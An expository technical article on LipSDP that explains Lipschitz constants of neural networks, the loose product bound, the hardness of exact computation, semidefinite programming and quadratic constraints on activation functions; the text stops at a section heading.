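# LipSDP: bounding a neural network's Lipschitz constant by semidefinite programming

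## Lipschitz constants, the product bound and semidefinite programs

LipSDP computes an upper bound on a trained neural network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how strongly the network's output can react to a change in its input. It finds the bound by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem long used in control engineering. Such bounds are mainly used to certify that no small disturbance of an image or a sensor reading will change a classifier's answer, and to help prove that a machine controlled by a network stays stable.

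### The network and its Lipschitz constant

A feed-forward network passes its input through a chain of hidden layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function $\varphi$ to every coordinate separately. With $\ell$ hidden layers, weight matrices $W_0,\dots,W_\ell$ and bias vectors $b_0,\dots,b_\ell$, the network $f$ is

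$$x_0 = x,\qquad x_{k+1} = \varphi(W_k x_k + b_k)\ \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,\ell-1,\qquad f(x) = W_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell .$$

Each coordinate of a hidden layer is one neuron. The most common activation function is ReLU, $\varphi(t)=\max(0,t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Authors disagree on whether the final step, which has no activation function, counts as a layer, so the same network may be called "two-layer" in one paper and "single-layer" in another. Counting only hidden layers avoids this confusion.

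The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length. For a function of one variable, $L$ is the steepest slope, up or down, that any chord of the graph can have or approach. The function $3x$ has Lipschitz constant 3 and ReLU has 1, while $x^2$ has none, because its chords get steeper without limit.

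For a matrix, the corresponding quantity is the spectral norm $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. It equals the largest singular value of $W$, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$. $W$ maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one), and $\|W\|$ is the length of its longest half-axis. The bias cancels in the difference $(Wx+b)-(Wy+b)=W(x-y)$, so the Lipschitz constant of the map $x\mapsto Wx+b$ is exactly $\|W\|$. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by $W^\top W$ gives a good approximation of $\|W\|$ with little computation, even for large matrices.

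Guaranteeing that small input changes won't alter a network's answer requires an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, because an underestimate can make the guarantee false. Suppose a network with a single output answers "yes" whenever $f(x)$ is positive, and $f(x)=0.5$ at some input. If the Lipschitz constant is at most 10, no change of the input shorter than 0.05 can turn the answer into a "no". If the true constant is 20 but is estimated at 10, that guarantee may be false, since a change of length 0.025 may be enough. An overestimate of 100 still gives a correct guarantee, but only for changes shorter than 0.005. A method is sound if the number it returns is never below the true constant. Sampling many inputs and keeping the steepest slope is not sound, because the steepest point may lie between the samples.

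### The product bound

The simplest sound bound rests on one fact about composition, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, include among the basic tools of the subject. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L_g$ and $h$ has $L_h$, then

$$\|h(g(x))-h(g(y))\| \le L_h\,\|g(x)-g(y)\| \le L_h L_g\,\|x-y\| .$$

A network is a composition of this sort. Its affine steps have the constants $\|W_0\|,\dots,\|W_\ell\|$. For the activation functions, take ReLU or tanh, whose slopes lie between 0 and 1. Then $|\varphi(s)-\varphi(t)|\le|s-t|$ for any two numbers, and adding up the squares over all coordinates of a layer gives $\|\varphi(u)-\varphi(v)\|\le\|u-v\|$ for any two vectors. The activation step never increases a distance. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the vectors that two inputs $x$ and $y$ produce at layer $k$, it follows that

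$$\|x_{k+1}-y_{k+1}\| \le \|W_k(x_k-y_k)\| \le \|W_k\|\,\|x_k-y_k\| .$$

Applying this layer by layer, and then the final affine step, yields the product bound:

$$L \le \|W_\ell\|\,\|W_{\ell-1}\|\cdots\|W_0\| .$$

An activation function whose steepest slope is some other number $\beta$ contributes a further factor $\beta$ for each hidden layer.

The derivation goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that drew attention to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a classifier err. They computed the norms for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. None exceeds 11, but their product is roughly 790,000. They noted that a large bound does not show that harmful small changes exist, although a small bound guarantees that they do not.

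The product bound is usually far too large. Each inequality in its derivation can come close to equality for some pair of inputs, but the bound is exact only if the same pairs do so at every layer. Suppose one matrix stretches the east-west direction by 10 and leaves north-south alone, and the next stretches north-south by 10 and leaves east-west alone. The product of their norms is 100, but together they stretch no vector by more than 10, because the second matrix does not stretch the direction that the first stretches most.

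Activation functions sit between the matrices and can repair such a mismatch only in part. Wherever the network is differentiable, the chain rule gives its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, as

$$J(x) = W_\ell D_\ell W_{\ell-1} D_{\ell-1}\cdots D_1 W_0 ,$$

where $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the activation functions in the $k$-th hidden layer at that input. The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of $\|J(x)\|$ over all inputs. For it to equal the product bound, the matrices $D_k$ would have to carry the direction in which one layer's longest outputs point onto the direction that the next layer stretches most, without loss of length. A diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1 can shrink or delete coordinates and do nothing else.

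How much the product bound overestimates the Lipschitz constant depends on the weights. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) analysed an idealised case where every matrix stretches one direction far more than all others, and these directions are random and unrelated from layer to layer. As the layers get wider, the largest fraction of length that any choice of activation slopes can carry from one such direction to the next tends to $1/\pi$. With four hidden layers, the product bound is then about $\pi^4$, or nearly 100, times too large. Trained weights are not random in this way, and Scaman and Virmaux present the figure as the best improvement one could hope for in their setting, not as a forecast for real networks.

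Some of the product bound's looseness has nothing to do with directions. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a two-neuron example, $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ followed by $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The product bound is a million, but $y$ is never negative, so $z$ is zero for every input and the true constant is 0. They also point out that $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda t)=\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for every positive $\lambda$. Multiplying all weights into a neuron, and its bias, by $\lambda$ and dividing all weights out of it by $\lambda$ therefore leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling does change the product bound and can make it arbitrarily large, so the bound depends partly on which weights are used to represent the function.

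The true Lipschitz constant also depends on the biases, which do not appear in the product bound. Take $d$ tanh neurons with a single input and all weights equal to one, so that $f(x)=\tanh(x+b_1)+\dots+\tanh(x+b_d)$. Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt d$, so the product bound is $d$. If the biases are equal, all neurons are steepest at the same input and the true constant is $d$. If the biases are far apart, the steep parts do not coincide and the constant is barely above 1.

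### The exact constant is NP-hard

With so loose a bound one would prefer the exact value, but no efficient algorithm for it is likely to exist. A small family of networks shows where the difficulty comes from. Let

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1^\top x)+\dots+\mathrm{ReLU}(a_n^\top x),$$

with one hidden layer, no biases and every output weight equal to one. At a given input the gradient of $f$ is the sum of those vectors $a_r$ whose neurons are active. The Lipschitz constant turns out to be the length of the longest vector that one can form by adding up some subset of $a_1,\dots,a_n$. (Every subset is a fair candidate, even one that no input activates: an input pointing along the longest sum activates neurons whose vectors add up to something at least as long.) There are $2^n$ subsets, and no general shortcut for finding the best one. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks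 Remain Hard to Certify*, proved that deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete even for these networks. Scaman and Virmaux had already established NP-hardness for general networks with one hidden ReLU layer, by a reduction from the problem of maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube.

The Lipschitz constant is easier to compute for networks with few inputs. A ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many regions of its input space, so one can list the regions and take the largest Jacobian norm. With $d$ inputs and at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer, the number of regions grows at most like $n^{\ell d}$, which is polynomial in $n$ for fixed $d$ and $\ell$ but soon becomes unmanageable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this enumeration is essentially the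 best possible method under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems need exponential time.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Unless P = NP, every sound polynomial-time method, including LipSDP, must therefore overestimate the constant for some networks, and for these deeper networks the overestimate can exceed any fixed factor. The realistic aim is a bound that takes polynomial time to compute, never falls below the true constant and is much tighter than the product bound on the networks people use.

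### Semidefinite programs and the Schur complement

A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, in symbols $M\succeq0$, if $z^\top Mz\ge0$ for every vector $z$. Equivalently, none of its eigenvalues is negative. It is positive definite, $M\succ0$, if $z^\top Mz>0$ for every nonzero $z$. Reversing the inequalities gives negative semidefinite and negative definite matrices, $M\preceq0$ and $M\prec0$. For a two-by-two matrix the condition is easy to write out:

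$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ b & c\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad a\ge0,\quad c\ge0\quad\text{and}\quad ac\ge b^2 .$$

A linear matrix inequality, or LMI, is the requirement that a matrix be positive (or negative) semidefinite when its entries are linear functions of some unknowns, constants allowed. A semidefinite program, or SDP, asks for the smallest value of a linear function of the unknowns subject to an LMI. Here is one with two unknowns:

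$$\text{minimise } s+t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{pmatrix} s & 1\\ 1 & t\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The constraint means that $s$ and $t$ are nonnegative and $st\ge1$. The permitted region lies on and above one branch of a hyperbola, and the minimum is 2, at $s=t=1$. Although the unknowns enter the matrix linearly, the region has a curved boundary, which a linear program could not describe exactly because its constraints give only flat sides.

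Vandenberghe and Boyd's survey *Semidefinite Programming* (1996) explains why SDPs are tractable. Every weighted average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite, so the feasible set of an SDP is convex and any local minimum is a global one. Interior-point methods, the standard solvers, reach any given accuracy in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

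Most inequalities of interest do not start out linear in the unknowns. The usual tool for making them so is the Schur complement rule, for which Gallier (2019), in *The Schur Complement and Symmetric Positive Semidefinite (and Definite) Matrices*, gives full proofs. Divide a symmetric matrix into blocks, with $A$ and $C$ symmetric. If $C\succ0$, then

$$\begin{pmatrix} A & B\\ B^\top & C\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad A-BC^{-1}B^\top\succeq0 .$$

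The matrix $A-BC^{-1}B^\top$ is the Schur complement of $C$. Splitting $z$ into matching parts $u$ and $v$ shows why the rule holds. The quadratic form becomes $u^\top Au+2u^\top Bv+v^\top Cv$. For fixed $u$, its minimum is $u^\top(A-BC^{-1}B^\top)u$, reached at $v=-C^{-1}B^\top u$. The form is therefore nonnegative everywhere exactly when this minimum is nonnegative for every $u$. In the two-by-two case, the rule becomes $a-b^2/c\ge0$, which is again $ac\ge b^2$.

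Two variants will be useful. If $C\prec0$, the signs reverse, and the block matrix is negative semidefinite exactly when $A-BC^{-1}B^\top\preceq0$. If $C$ is positive semidefinite but not invertible, a pseudo-inverse replaces $C^{-1}$, and every column of $B^\top$ must also lie in the range of $C$. For two-by-two matrices, this extra condition reduces to $b=0$ whenever $c=0$.

The rule already turns the simplest Lipschitz question into an SDP. A matrix $W$ satisfies $\|Wz\|\le\sqrt\rho\,\|z\|$ for all $z$ exactly when $\rho\|z\|^2-\|Wz\|^2$ is never negative, that is, when $\rho I-W^\top W\succeq0$. By the Schur complement rule with $C=I$, this is the same as

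$$\begin{pmatrix} \rho I & W^\top\\ W & I\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 ,$$

and the smallest $\rho$ that satisfies it is $\|W\|^2$. For the single row $W=(3\ \ 4)$ the answer is $\rho=25$, so the Lipschitz constant is 5. Nobody needs an SDP to find a spectral norm, but in this form a Lipschitz bound is a matrix inequality, to which one can add further information about the function.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses semidefinite programming to bound the Lipschitz constant of networks with activation functions. Its method, LipSDP, replaces each activation function with quadratic inequalities that the function always satisfies. It then solves a semidefinite program for the smallest Lipschitz bound it can certify from those inequalities and the weight matrices.

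## Describing an activation function by quadratic inequalities

LipSDP replaces an activation function with inequalities that all follow from one property, which is that the slope of every chord of the function's graph lies between two known numbers. This property does not determine the function. ReLU, tanh and the straight line $t/2$ all have chord slopes between 0 and 1, so a bound derived from that fact alone holds for a network built from any of them.

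### From chord slopes to a quadratic form

A function $\varphi$ of one variable is slope-restricted on $[\alpha,\beta]$ if

$$\alpha\le\frac{\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)}{x-y}\le\beta\qquad\text{for all } x\ne y .$$

For ReLU the slope interval is $[0,1]$. The chord has slope 1 if both inputs are positive, slope 0 if both are negative, and a slope between 0 and 1 if one is positive and the other negative.

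To turn this into a quadratic inequality, let $s$ be the slope of a chord. It lies in $[\alpha,\beta]$ exactly when $s-\alpha$ is nonnegative and $s-\beta$ is nonpositive, which for $\alpha\le\beta$ is the same as

$$(s-\alpha)(s-\beta)\le0 .$$

Now write $\Delta x=x-y$ and $\Delta\varphi=\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)$, so that $s=\Delta\varphi/\Delta x$. Multiplying by the positive number $(\Delta x)^2$ removes the fraction:

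$$(\Delta\varphi-\alpha\,\Delta x)(\Delta\varphi-\beta\,\Delta x)\le0 .$$

Expanding the product and multiplying by $-2$, which reverses the sign and keeps halves out of the matrix, gives the form that Fazlyab and colleagues use:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta x\\ \Delta\varphi\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix}-2\alpha\beta & \alpha+\beta\\ \alpha+\beta & -2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta x\\ \Delta\varphi\end{pmatrix}\ge0 .$$

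With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, the left-hand side is $2\,\Delta\varphi\,(\Delta x-\Delta\varphi)$. For ReLU at the inputs 3 and $-1$, the inputs differ by 4 and the outputs by 3, so the expression equals $2\cdot3\cdot1=6$. At 3 and 1, both differences are 2 and the expression is 0. The inequality excludes an output difference of 5 for an input difference of 4, because the output changes too much and the expression would be $2\cdot5\cdot(-1)=-10$. It also excludes an output difference of $-1$ for the same input difference, because the output decreases as the input increases and the expression would again be $-10$.

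For a single ReLU neuron with unrestricted inputs, every pair of input and output differences that this inequality permits can occur. For any $\Delta x>0$ and any slope $s$ between 0 and 1, the inputs $s\,\Delta x$ and $-(1-s)\,\Delta x$ differ by $\Delta x$, and ReLU maps them to $s\,\Delta x$ and 0, which differ by $s\,\Delta x$. The inequality is looser for tanh. Two tanh outputs always differ by less than 2, but the inequality permits a difference of 10 when the inputs are 10 apart.

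Slope restriction compares two arbitrary points of the graph. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) distinguishes it from the older sector condition, which requires only that the graph lie between the lines $\alpha t$ and $\beta t$ through the origin. Slope restriction amounts to a sector condition centred on every point of the graph. The sector condition at the origin does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant. For example, the function $t\sin^2t$ satisfies it with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, but has no Lipschitz constant because its derivative, $\sin^2t+t\sin2t$, takes arbitrarily large values.

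### Many neurons at once

A layer applies $\varphi$ to each of $n$ coordinates. Write $\phi$ for the resulting function from vectors to vectors, $\phi(x)=(\varphi(x_1),\dots,\varphi(x_n))$. A function of this kind satisfies the incremental quadratic constraint defined by a symmetric $2n\times2n$ matrix $Q$ if

$$\begin{pmatrix}x-y\\ \phi(x)-\phi(y)\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}Q\begin{pmatrix}x-y\\ \phi(x)-\phi(y)\end{pmatrix}\ge0\qquad\text{for all vectors } x \text{ and } y .$$

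If two matrices define valid constraints, so does any sum of them with nonnegative weights, because the same weighted sum of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. The valid matrices therefore form a convex set, which is required for searching over them with a semidefinite program.

A whole family of valid matrices comes from the scalar inequality. Choose nonnegative weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, one per neuron, and place them on the diagonal of a matrix $T$, the multiplier matrix. Lemma 1 of Fazlyab and colleagues, in its corrected form, states that if $\varphi$ is slope-restricted on $[\alpha,\beta]$, then $\phi$ satisfies the incremental quadratic constraint defined by

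$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}-2\alpha\beta\,T & (\alpha+\beta)\,T\\ (\alpha+\beta)\,T & -2T\end{pmatrix}.$$

The proof is an expansion. Since $T$ is diagonal, no product of two different coordinates appears, and the quadratic form equals

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\Bigl(-2\alpha\beta(\Delta x_i)^2+2(\alpha+\beta)\,\Delta x_i\,\Delta\varphi_i-2(\Delta\varphi_i)^2\Bigr),$$

where $\Delta x_i=x_i-y_i$ and $\Delta\varphi_i=\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(y_i)$. Each bracket is the scalar expression for one neuron, so it is nonnegative. The weights are nonnegative too, and the lemma follows.

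Two ReLU neurons map the input vectors $(3,-2)$ and $(-1,2)$ to the outputs $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The input differences are $(4,-4)$ and the output differences are $(3,-2)$. The first neuron contributes $2\cdot3\cdot(4-3)=6$ and the second $2\cdot(-2)\cdot(-4+2)=8$, so the quadratic form is $6\lambda_1+8\lambda_2$. This is nonnegative for all nonnegative weights, but $\lambda_1=-2$ and $\lambda_2=1$ would make it $-4$.

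Summing the inequalities loses no information as long as the weights stay free. Setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 recovers the inequality of a single neuron, so the family of all diagonal $T$ is equivalent to the $n$ scalar inequalities together. A fixed $T$ is weaker because it can allow output changes that violate one of these inequalities. Suppose the inputs of two neurons change by $(1,0)$, and consider the output changes $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. With $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, the form for $[0,1]$ is $\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$, so the inequality holds. But the second neuron's input did not change, so its output cannot have changed either. The weights $\lambda_1=0$, $\lambda_2=1$ rule out these output changes, since they give $-\tfrac12$.

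The first version of the paper by Fazlyab and colleagues allowed $T$ to contain terms joining pairs of neurons. The lemma is false with those terms, and the revised paper allows only a diagonal $T$.

### Why the biases drop out

If a layer with weight matrix $W$ receives the vectors $x$ and $y$, the inputs to its neurons differ by $W(x-y)$, whatever the bias. The quadratic constraint involves only differences, so the biases do not appear in LipSDP's semidefinite program.

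This is convenient, but it limits how tight the bound can be. Two networks with the same weights but different biases always receive the same bound, which must hold for both. For the earlier example of $d$ tanh neurons with a single input, any method that uses only these constraints and the weights must return at least $d$, even when the biases are so far apart that the true constant is barely above 1.

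Biases can affect the Lipschitz bound when inputs are restricted to a bounded region. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, first compute a range for each neuron's input, which depends on the biases, and then use the chord slopes that occur within that range. For a tanh neuron whose input stays between 1 and 2, the slope interval shrinks from $[0,1]$ to about $[0.07,\,0.42]$. Each neuron then has its own $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. The same proof of the lemma still works, because each bracket in the sum concerns one neuron and may use that neuron's interval. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, proved that narrowing any neuron's interval never increases the resulting Lipschitz bound.

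### The slope intervals of common activation functions

By the mean value theorem, the slope of any chord of a differentiable function equals the derivative at some point between the chord's ends. The smallest interval containing every chord slope therefore runs from the infimum of the derivative to its supremum. The same rule works for functions with corners, such as ReLU, if one uses the slopes on either side of each corner.

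| Activation function | Formula | Smallest valid interval |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,t)$ | $[0,\,1]$ |
| Leaky ReLU, $0<a<1$ | $t$ for $t\ge0$, $at$ for $t<0$ | $[a,\,1]$ |
| ELU, $a>0$ | $t$ for $t\ge0$, $a(e^t-1)$ for $t<0$ | $[0,\,\max(1,a)]$ |
| tanh | $\tanh t$ | $[0,\,1]$ |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ | $[0,\,1/4]$ |
| GELU | $t\,\Phi(t)$ | about $[-0.129,\,1.129]$ |
| SiLU | $t\,\sigma(t)$ | about $[-0.100,\,1.100]$ |

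In the formula for GELU, $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most $t$.

The derivative of the sigmoid is $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, a product of two numbers that add up to 1, so it never exceeds $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. Fazlyab and colleagues nevertheless give the slope interval as $[0,1]$, as do Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas. The wider interval is still sound, but it loosens the bound considerably. A function with slopes in $[0,\tfrac14]$ is a quarter of a function with slopes in $[0,1]$, and the factor $\tfrac14$ can move into the next weight matrix. Using $[0,\tfrac14]$ therefore divides the LipSDP bound by exactly 4 for every hidden layer, or by 64 for a network with three hidden layers.

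An interval that is too narrow is worse, since it can make the bound unsound. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas state that ELU is slope-restricted on $[0,1]$ for every $a>0$. But its slope just to the left of zero is close to $a$, so this is true only for $a\le1$, including the usual choice $a=1$.

Some activation functions have slopes that don't stay within any finite interval. For example, the square of ReLU, which a few language models use, gets steeper without limit, so a network containing it need not have a global Lipschitz constant. Other activation functions, such as MaxMin and GroupSort, act on several coordinates at once. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives separate constraints for MaxMin and GroupSort.

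### Activation functions with negative slopes

Fazlyab and colleagues write that all activation functions used in deep learning are slope-restricted with $0\le\alpha<\beta<\infty$. GELU and SiLU are counterexamples, and both predate the paper. GELU is common in language models, and Xu and Sivaranjani list SiLU among the activation functions in common use. Both functions decrease over part of the negative axis, which violates the condition $\alpha\ge 0$. For example, as $t$ rises from $-2$ to $-1$, GELU falls from about $-0.046$ to $-0.159$, an average slope of about $-0.113$.

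The error is in the statement about activation functions, and it does not damage the lemma. A number $s$ lies in $[\alpha,\beta]$ exactly when $(s-\alpha)(s-\beta)\le0$, whatever the signs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The remaining steps multiply by a square and add up terms with nonnegative weights, and neither step depends on the sign of $\alpha$. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, accordingly state the diagonal constraint for any finite interval. For $[-1,1]$ the off-diagonal blocks vanish and the constraint reads

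$$2\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\bigl((\Delta x_i)^2-(\Delta\varphi_i)^2\bigr)\ge0 ,$$

which says only that no neuron increases a distance. The interval $[0,1]$ adds the information that the output never moves against the input, and Gokhale and colleagues show that ignoring this makes stability conditions for recurrent networks needlessly strict.

For GELU, the two ends of the interval add up to 1, and the scalar matrix is approximately

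$$\begin{pmatrix}0.291 & 1\\ 1 & -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left entry, $-2\alpha\beta$, is now positive, whereas it is zero for ReLU and negative for leaky ReLU. For the chord from $-2$ to $-1$, the quadratic form is about 0.04, so the inequality holds. With the interval $[0,1]$, the same chord would give about $-0.25$, which violates the inequality. Running LipSDP on a GELU network with the ReLU settings can therefore give a result that is too small. For example, the network $f(t)=\mathrm{GELU}(t)$, with one neuron and both weights equal to 1, has Lipschitz constant 1.129, but LipSDP with these settings would return 1.

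Not every later algorithm accepts a negative $\alpha$. The fast variant of Xu and Sivaranjani's method replaces the semidefinite programs with explicit formulas, but it requires that the two ends of each neuron's interval not have opposite signs. Their other variants work with any finite interval.

### Gradients of convex functions

Fazlyab and colleagues also express the same idea by interpreting activation functions as gradients of convex potential functions. For a single variable, a potential of $\varphi$ is an antiderivative, a function $\psi$ with $\psi'=\varphi$. ReLU has the potential $\tfrac12\max(0,t)^2$, tanh has $\log\cosh t$, and the sigmoid has $\log(1+e^t)$. All three are convex.

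Every continuous function $\varphi$ of one variable has an antiderivative $\psi$, and $\psi$ is convex exactly when $\varphi$ never decreases, meaning that no chord of $\varphi$ slopes downwards. We can therefore interpret $\varphi$ as the derivative of a convex function when $\alpha\ge0$, but not when $\varphi$ is GELU or SiLU. The upper limit $\beta$ on the slopes is a separate requirement, which optimisation theorists call smoothness of the potential $\psi$. For example, $t^3$ is the derivative of the convex function $t^4/4$, but its slopes have no upper limit.

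Papers often don't clearly distinguish these conditions. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) describes continuous activation functions in general as gradients of convex potentials and infers from this that they are slope-restricted. Neither step holds without further assumptions. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues repeats this description.

Convexity is more useful for functions that mix their coordinates, such as softmax, which turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to 1 by exponentiating every coordinate and dividing by the total. Softmax is the gradient of the convex function $\log(e^{x_1}+\dots+e^{x_n})$, so a standard theorem of convex optimisation gives the incremental quadratic constraint above for $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, but only with equal weights, $T=\lambda I$. Unequal weights can fail because changing only the first input also changes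 the second output. If all the weight is on the second coordinate, the input difference there is 0 but the output difference is not, so the quadratic form is negative. For functions that act on each coordinate separately, the slope argument works without convexity and gives one free weight per neuron.

### Origins in control engineering

Control engineers have used such inequalities since the 1960s. A typical problem is a feedback loop with linear components and one nonlinear component whose exact curve is unknown, such as an amplifier that saturates. If an engineer can prove the loop stable from an inequality on the curve alone, the loop is stable for every curve that satisfies the inequality. Hashemi and colleagues trace the approach to work by George Zames, by Vladimir Yakubovich, and by Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer.

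Zames and Peter Falb studied slope-restricted components in 1968. The same curve acts on the signal at every moment, so one can compare its inputs and outputs at two different times as well as at one. Zames-Falb multipliers use these comparisons, and constraints that join two neurons are based on the same idea. In 1997, Megretski and Rantzer brought many such results together as integral quadratic constraints, which require a quadratic expression in a component's input and output signals to be nonnegative when integrated over the whole signal, though not necessarily at each instant. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, treat the ReLU constraints as a special case of this framework.

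The version with differences comes from the design of observers, which are algorithms that estimate a machine's internal state from its measured outputs. A nonlinear component $\phi$ contributes $\phi(\hat x)-\phi(x)$ to the way the estimation error $\hat x-x$ evolves. Behçet Açıkmeşe and Martin Corless built observers on incremental quadratic constraints in a 2011 article, which Fazlyab and colleagues cite for the definition. Corless and co-workers later extended the approach from estimating the state to controlling it, in *Observer-Based Controllers for Incrementally Quadratic Nonlinear Systems with Disturbances* (2018). *Observer design for Lur'e-type systems via injection of a reconstructed nonlinear output* (2026) still uses the method. It assumes a slope limit for each component, and also treats the case where each component is known only to be increasing, which would not be enough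 for a Lipschitz bound because the slope then has no upper limit.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas applied the technique to neural networks a few months before LipSDP, to check whether every input from a given set leads to an output in a safe set. Their method replaces the activation functions with quadratic constraints on their inputs and outputs, so anything that holds for all values satisfying the constraints also holds for the network. The constraints apply to the vector $(x,\phi(x),1)$ rather than to differences. The extra 1 lets them express fixed limits, such as the fact that ReLU is never negative, and keeps the biases in the problem. The researchers also suggested further uses for the framework, such as bounding the Lipschitz constant. LipSDP uses the incremental form for this because the Lipschitz constant concerns pairs of inputs.

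## The matrix inequality that certifies a bound

A network $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt\rho$ exactly when

$$\rho\,\|x-y\|^2-\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2\ge0\quad\text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y .$$

This is an incremental quadratic constraint like those on the activation functions, but it applies to the whole network. Fazlyab and colleagues build LipSDP on this observation. If the constraints on the neurons imply the network's constraint, then $\sqrt\rho$ is a valid bound, and a single matrix inequality is enough to prove the implication.

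### The theorem for one hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_1\phi(W_0x+b_0)+b_1$, whose activation function is slope-restricted on $[\alpha,\beta]$. For a number $\rho$ and a multiplier matrix $T$ (diagonal, with nonnegative entries), define

$$M(\rho,T)=\begin{pmatrix}-2\alpha\beta\,W_0^\top TW_0-\rho I & (\alpha+\beta)\,W_0^\top T\\ (\alpha+\beta)\,TW_0 & W_1^\top W_1-2T\end{pmatrix}.$$

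Fazlyab and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if $M(\rho,T)\preceq0$ for some $\rho>0$ and some such $T$, then $\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le\sqrt\rho\,\|x-y\|$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$.

The terms containing $T$ come from the constraint on the neurons, with the difference between their inputs written as $W_0(x-y)$. The term $-\rho I$ accounts for the change in the network's input, and $W_1^\top W_1$ accounts for the change in its output.

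To prove the theorem, take any two inputs $x$ and $y$. Let $\Delta_0=x-y$ be their difference and $\Delta_1=\phi(W_0x+b_0)-\phi(W_0y+b_0)$ the resulting difference between the outputs of the hidden layer. The activation functions satisfy their incremental quadratic constraint, so

$$q:=-2\alpha\beta\,\Delta_0^\top W_0^\top TW_0\Delta_0+2(\alpha+\beta)\,\Delta_0^\top W_0^\top T\Delta_1-2\,\Delta_1^\top T\Delta_1\ \ge\ 0 .$$

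Since $M(\rho,T)$ is negative semidefinite, its quadratic form is at most zero at the vector $(\Delta_0,\Delta_1)$. Multiplying out gives

$$q-\rho\,\|\Delta_0\|^2+\|W_1\Delta_1\|^2\ \le\ 0 .$$

Together, the two inequalities yield

$$\|W_1\Delta_1\|^2\ \le\ \rho\,\|\Delta_0\|^2-q\ \le\ \rho\,\|\Delta_0\|^2 .$$

The output bias cancels, so $W_1\Delta_1=f(x)-f(y)$, and taking square roots completes the proof.

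The proof uses the activation function only to claim that $q\ge0$. If that claim is false for some choice of $T$, the matrix inequality does not certify a bound. The original variant with coupled neurons failed for this reason. It doesn't matter how a valid $T$ was found. Anyone who has the weights, $\rho$ and $T$ can check the certificate by confirming that the largest eigenvalue of $M(\rho,T)$ is not positive.

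The smallest possible example shows what the multipliers do. Take one input and one neuron with slopes in $[0,1]$, and let both weights be 1. With a single multiplier $\lambda$,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-\rho & \lambda\\ \lambda & 1-2\lambda\end{pmatrix},$$

which is negative semidefinite exactly when $\lambda>\tfrac12$ and $\rho\ge\lambda^2/(2\lambda-1)$. The best choice is $\lambda=1$, which gives $\rho=1$, the exact answer for ReLU and tanh. With $\lambda=2$ the smallest possible $\rho$ is about 1.33, and with $\lambda=0.6$ it is 1.8.

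To see why, write $\Delta_1=s\,\Delta_0$, where $s$ is the slope of a chord. The matrix inequality then requires

$$\rho\ \ge\ s^2+2\lambda\,s(1-s)\quad\text{for every real number } s ,$$

including slopes that the neuron cannot have. The term $2\lambda s(1-s)$ is negative for slopes outside $[0,1]$, where it offsets the growth of $s^2$. With $\lambda=0.6$ it is too weak to do so, and the worst case is the impossible slope $s=3$. With $\lambda=2$ it deals easily with impossible slopes but adds too much at permitted ones, and the worst case is $s=\tfrac23$.

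### The S-procedure

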